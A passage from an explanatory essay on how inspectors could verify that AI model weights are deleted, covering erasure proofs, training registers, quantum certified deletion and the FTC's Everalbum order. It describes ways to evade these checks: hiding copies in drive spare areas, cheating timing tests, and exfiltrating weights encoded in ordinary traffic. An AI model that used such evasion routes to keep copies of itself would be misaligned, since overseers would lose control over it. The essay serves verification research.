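Calculating the fingerprint might take about as long again, because the server has to read everything back. Instead of bringing 33 TB of random data, the inspector could bring a short secret key on a laptop and use a fast computer to generate an unpredictable stream from it. The guarantee would then depend on nobody being able to break the cipher that produces the stream.

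Testing one server takes a manageable amount of time, but testing 1,000 one after another would take about a month at the faster speed. Meanwhile, the developer's staff could move the model from an untested server to one that had already passed. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to test all the servers at once or seal each one when it passed.

Timing the replies works poorly in a data centre. A flash drive takes very roughly 100 microseconds to find a block, while a neighbouring server can send the same block from its working memory in a few microseconds. An operator who cheats by using that server would therefore reply faster than one who honestly reads from the drive. Inspectors in the building should unplug the network cables instead.

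The test also doesn't cover the flash drives' spare area. If that area were proportionally as large as in the NIST guide's example, 30 TB of drives would have about 4 TB of it, enough for four copies of a 1 TB model. A developer that had tampered with the drives' controllers could hide a copy there and still pass the test.

Inspectors can use a simpler procedure for an AI server. They can switch it off, which clears the GPUs and main memory, then remove the drives and watch somebody melt them. The owner keeps the GPUs, which cost far more than the drives. Proofs of secure erasure are more useful for a device that inspectors can't reach, but then the inspectors can't be sure that the device has no outside help.

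Either way, an inspector can become very confident that a known machine is empty, but the test provides no evidence about a copy that somebody made the day before and took home.

### Records from the first day of training

To learn anything about copies elsewhere, inspectors need to know where the weights have been. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways for states to check on each other's AI projects. The goals they examine are locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that safety tests used the right model. They did not design these measures for deletion, but governments could combine several of them into a deletion agreement:

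1. Before training starts, inspectors count the chips in the data centre, install cameras, and fit seals that show whether anyone has opened the hardware.
2. During training, each chip regularly records a hash of the weights in its memory and signs it with a secret key of its own. The operator also keeps a *training transcript*, containing the checkpoints, data and settings that someone would need to repeat the run.
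3. Inspectors repeat short segments of the training on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the recorded hashes, the transcript is probably genuine.
4. The weights never leave the data centre, and a register lists every copy inside it.
5. When the time comes to delete the model, inspectors watch the destruction of each copy on the register.

Scher and Thiergart rate a measure's feasibility as "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The times in the table cover both design and implementation.

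| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year | The transcripts contain trade secrets, so inspectors need a secure place to check them |
| Hashes recorded by each chip | Medium | 1–5 years | Today's chips may not be secure enough |
| Proof that a transcript is genuine | Medium | 1–3 years | A false transcript might lead to the same hashes |
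| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years | It may require new chips |
| Seals and cameras that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years | They don't prevent it |
| Chips that stop working if opened | Medium | 1–5 years | Some versions mean replacing existing chips |
| Weights confined to one data centre | Medium | 1–5 years | The security has to hold against the country that runs the site |
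| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year | Someone has to know about the copy and be willing to talk |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings. They assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic.

An inspector can use the hashes in the log to recognize only exact copies of the model, because changing even one weight slightly produces a completely different hash. The log is also only as reliable as the people who keep it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes training data and records hashes of its models and files, but acknowledges that these records don't protect against a malicious operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. Signatures from the chips would make forging the records harder,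 provided that the operator couldn't extract the chips' keys.

The amount of data that leaves the building may be better evidence than the hashes. If sealed equipment shows that only 90 GB went out over the network during a 90-day training run, no complete copy of a 1 TB model can have left that way, even compressed to half its size. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody carries a copy out on portable drives.

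This evidence weakens once the model starts answering the public. A service that writes a billion words a day sends out about 6 GB of text daily, or 1 TB in less than six months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer could encode a model in data that looks harmless as it enters or leaves a cluster. Customers would still need sensible answers, so only part of the traffic could carry hidden weights, but a popular service might run for years. Deletion is therefore easiest to verify for a model that has never left the building where it was trained and never had customers.

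The records must also begin when training begins. A developer can register the existing copies of an older model, but inspectors would have to trust that the list was complete. No developer is publicly known to have trained a leading model under such inspection, so the method can't be used on today's leading models.

If every part of the system worked, the inspectors could be fairly confident that the register was complete, but probably not confident enough for a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could easily verify that a data centre is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but that protecting weights requires much tighter security, which is harder to verify.

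Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a country could keep a small but essential part of a model, such as one layer, in a single monitored data centre and run the rest anywhere. They propose this as a way to monitor the model's use, but it would also make the model easier to delete, because there would be fewer copies to account for. Destroying the layer would disable every copy of the rest, much as destroying a key makes encrypted files unreadable. However, the owner might be able to train a replacement layer, which would cost far less than retraining the whole model.

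### Quantum certified deletion

The recipient of an ordinary encrypted file can copy it before deleting it, and the sender can't tell. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, showed how to encrypt a message so that the recipient can prove that it has been deleted. They compare the encrypted message to a locked safe. If the recipient returns the safe unopened and has never had the key, they can't read what was inside, even if they get the key later.

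An ordinary file is a poor safe, because Bob can return it and keep a duplicate. But nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so Broadbent and Islam put part of the message's encryption into quantum particles. With photons, it works roughly as follows:

1. The sender, Alice, prepares a long series of photons that each carry a random bit. She gives some of them an upright polarization (horizontal or vertical) and the others a diagonal one, and keeps secret which are which.
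2. She uses the bits in the upright photons to scramble her message. The diagonal photons are there as a check.
3. To delete the message, Bob measures every photon diagonally and sends Alice the results. This reads the check bits correctly and permanently randomizes the upright photons, so nobody can unscramble the message any more.
4. Alice compares Bob's results with the check bits she prepared.

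If Bob had secretly measured every photon upright to save the bits that scramble the message, he would get each check bit right only half the time. With 100 check photons, his chance of passing would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Real equipment makes occasional errors, and Alice can allow for a few.

Broadbent and Islam's scheme gives a stronger guarantee than a cryptographic erase. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that after a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even if the key later becomes known. It also describes follow-up work whose guarantee would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

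The original scheme needs only equipment that can prepare and measure photons one at a time, which already exists. But Alice has to send the photons over a quantum channel, and only someone with her secret checking key can verify the deletion. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption and to a sender who uses only ordinary messages. Bob also has to preserve the photons' states until he decides whether to delete them, and nobody can yet preserve them for years.

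Quantum certified deletion can't help with weights that are already stored as ordinary files. A developer could encode one copy in photons and prove that it had deleted that copy, but the original file and its backups would remain. The technique wouldn't protect a new model for long either, because to run the model on ordinary chips, somebody has to decrypt the weights into a list of numbers that anyone with access can copy.

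A storage company that held an encrypted backup of a model, but never had the key, could use the technique to prove to the developer that it had kept nothing. A rival government would learn very little from this proof, because the developer would still have the original file.

### Deletion under oath

Regulators usually accept much weaker proof. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) facial recognition case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC (2021) alleged that the company promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) wrote that this appeared to be the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both improperly obtained data and what it had developed from that data.

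The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app. As proof, the company had to send the commission a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers.

Other terms of the order made lying riskier. Everalbum had to file a sworn compliance report after a year and keep the records needed to prove compliance. The FTC could demand further sworn reports, due within ten days, inspect records, and interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk. The order was to last 20 years. It also allowed Everalbum to keep a model if another law or a court case required it, as long as the company told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that requirement ended, Everalbum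 had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the model.

The FTC was relying on the word of a company that it had just accused of breaking a promise to delete. It still had some reason to believe the company, because an executive who signs a false statement risks prosecution, and an engineer who knows the truth may leave and report it. An old facial recognition model is unlikely to be worth that risk.

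A company that cares only about money will be deterred from keeping a model if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what it gains, so more valuable models require larger penalties. If a model is worth $100 million and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. The threat of prison for perjury may deter an executive more than a fine would, but courts can't use it against a foreign intelligence service.

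A sworn statement can also be honestly mistaken, because the executive can only swear to what the staff have found, and they may have missed a backup. Such a statement is good evidence that a company has stopped using a model openly, but much weaker evidence that no copy is left.

### What inspectors can count

States have accepted more intrusive checks when they had enough reason to. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mutual distrust. Scher and Thiergart borrow one of the treaties' methods, in which inspectors permanently watch a site's fence and everything that passes through its gates. They rate it as highly feasible within two years as a way to prevent anyone from removing chips from AI data centres.

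Checking inventories against records works better for missiles and chips than for model weights. A missile is large, and if a country hides one, inspectors can find the shortfall by comparing the factory's production records with the missiles they count. Copying a model leaves no such shortfall, because the developer can surrender the original and every registered copy and still keep an unregistered one.

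Inspectors can account for chips this way, however, which can give them some confidence that nobody is running a model, even if they can't show that it has been deleted.

Cryptographers are working on a related approach, in which an operator proves which model it is using. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to show that a model has "unlearned" particular data without revealing its weights. The operator publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights, and must then prove that each later answer or update came from those weights. The paper calls this guarantee "verifiable use". It does not cover deletion of the old weights, because an archived copy may remain on the device.

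This kind of proof covers only the answers that come with one. Somebody with an archived copy could run it on another machine without publishing any proofs. To rule that out, inspectors would still have to monitor every group of chips large enough to run the model, and they wouldn't know when to stop unless someone could prove that the last copy was gone.
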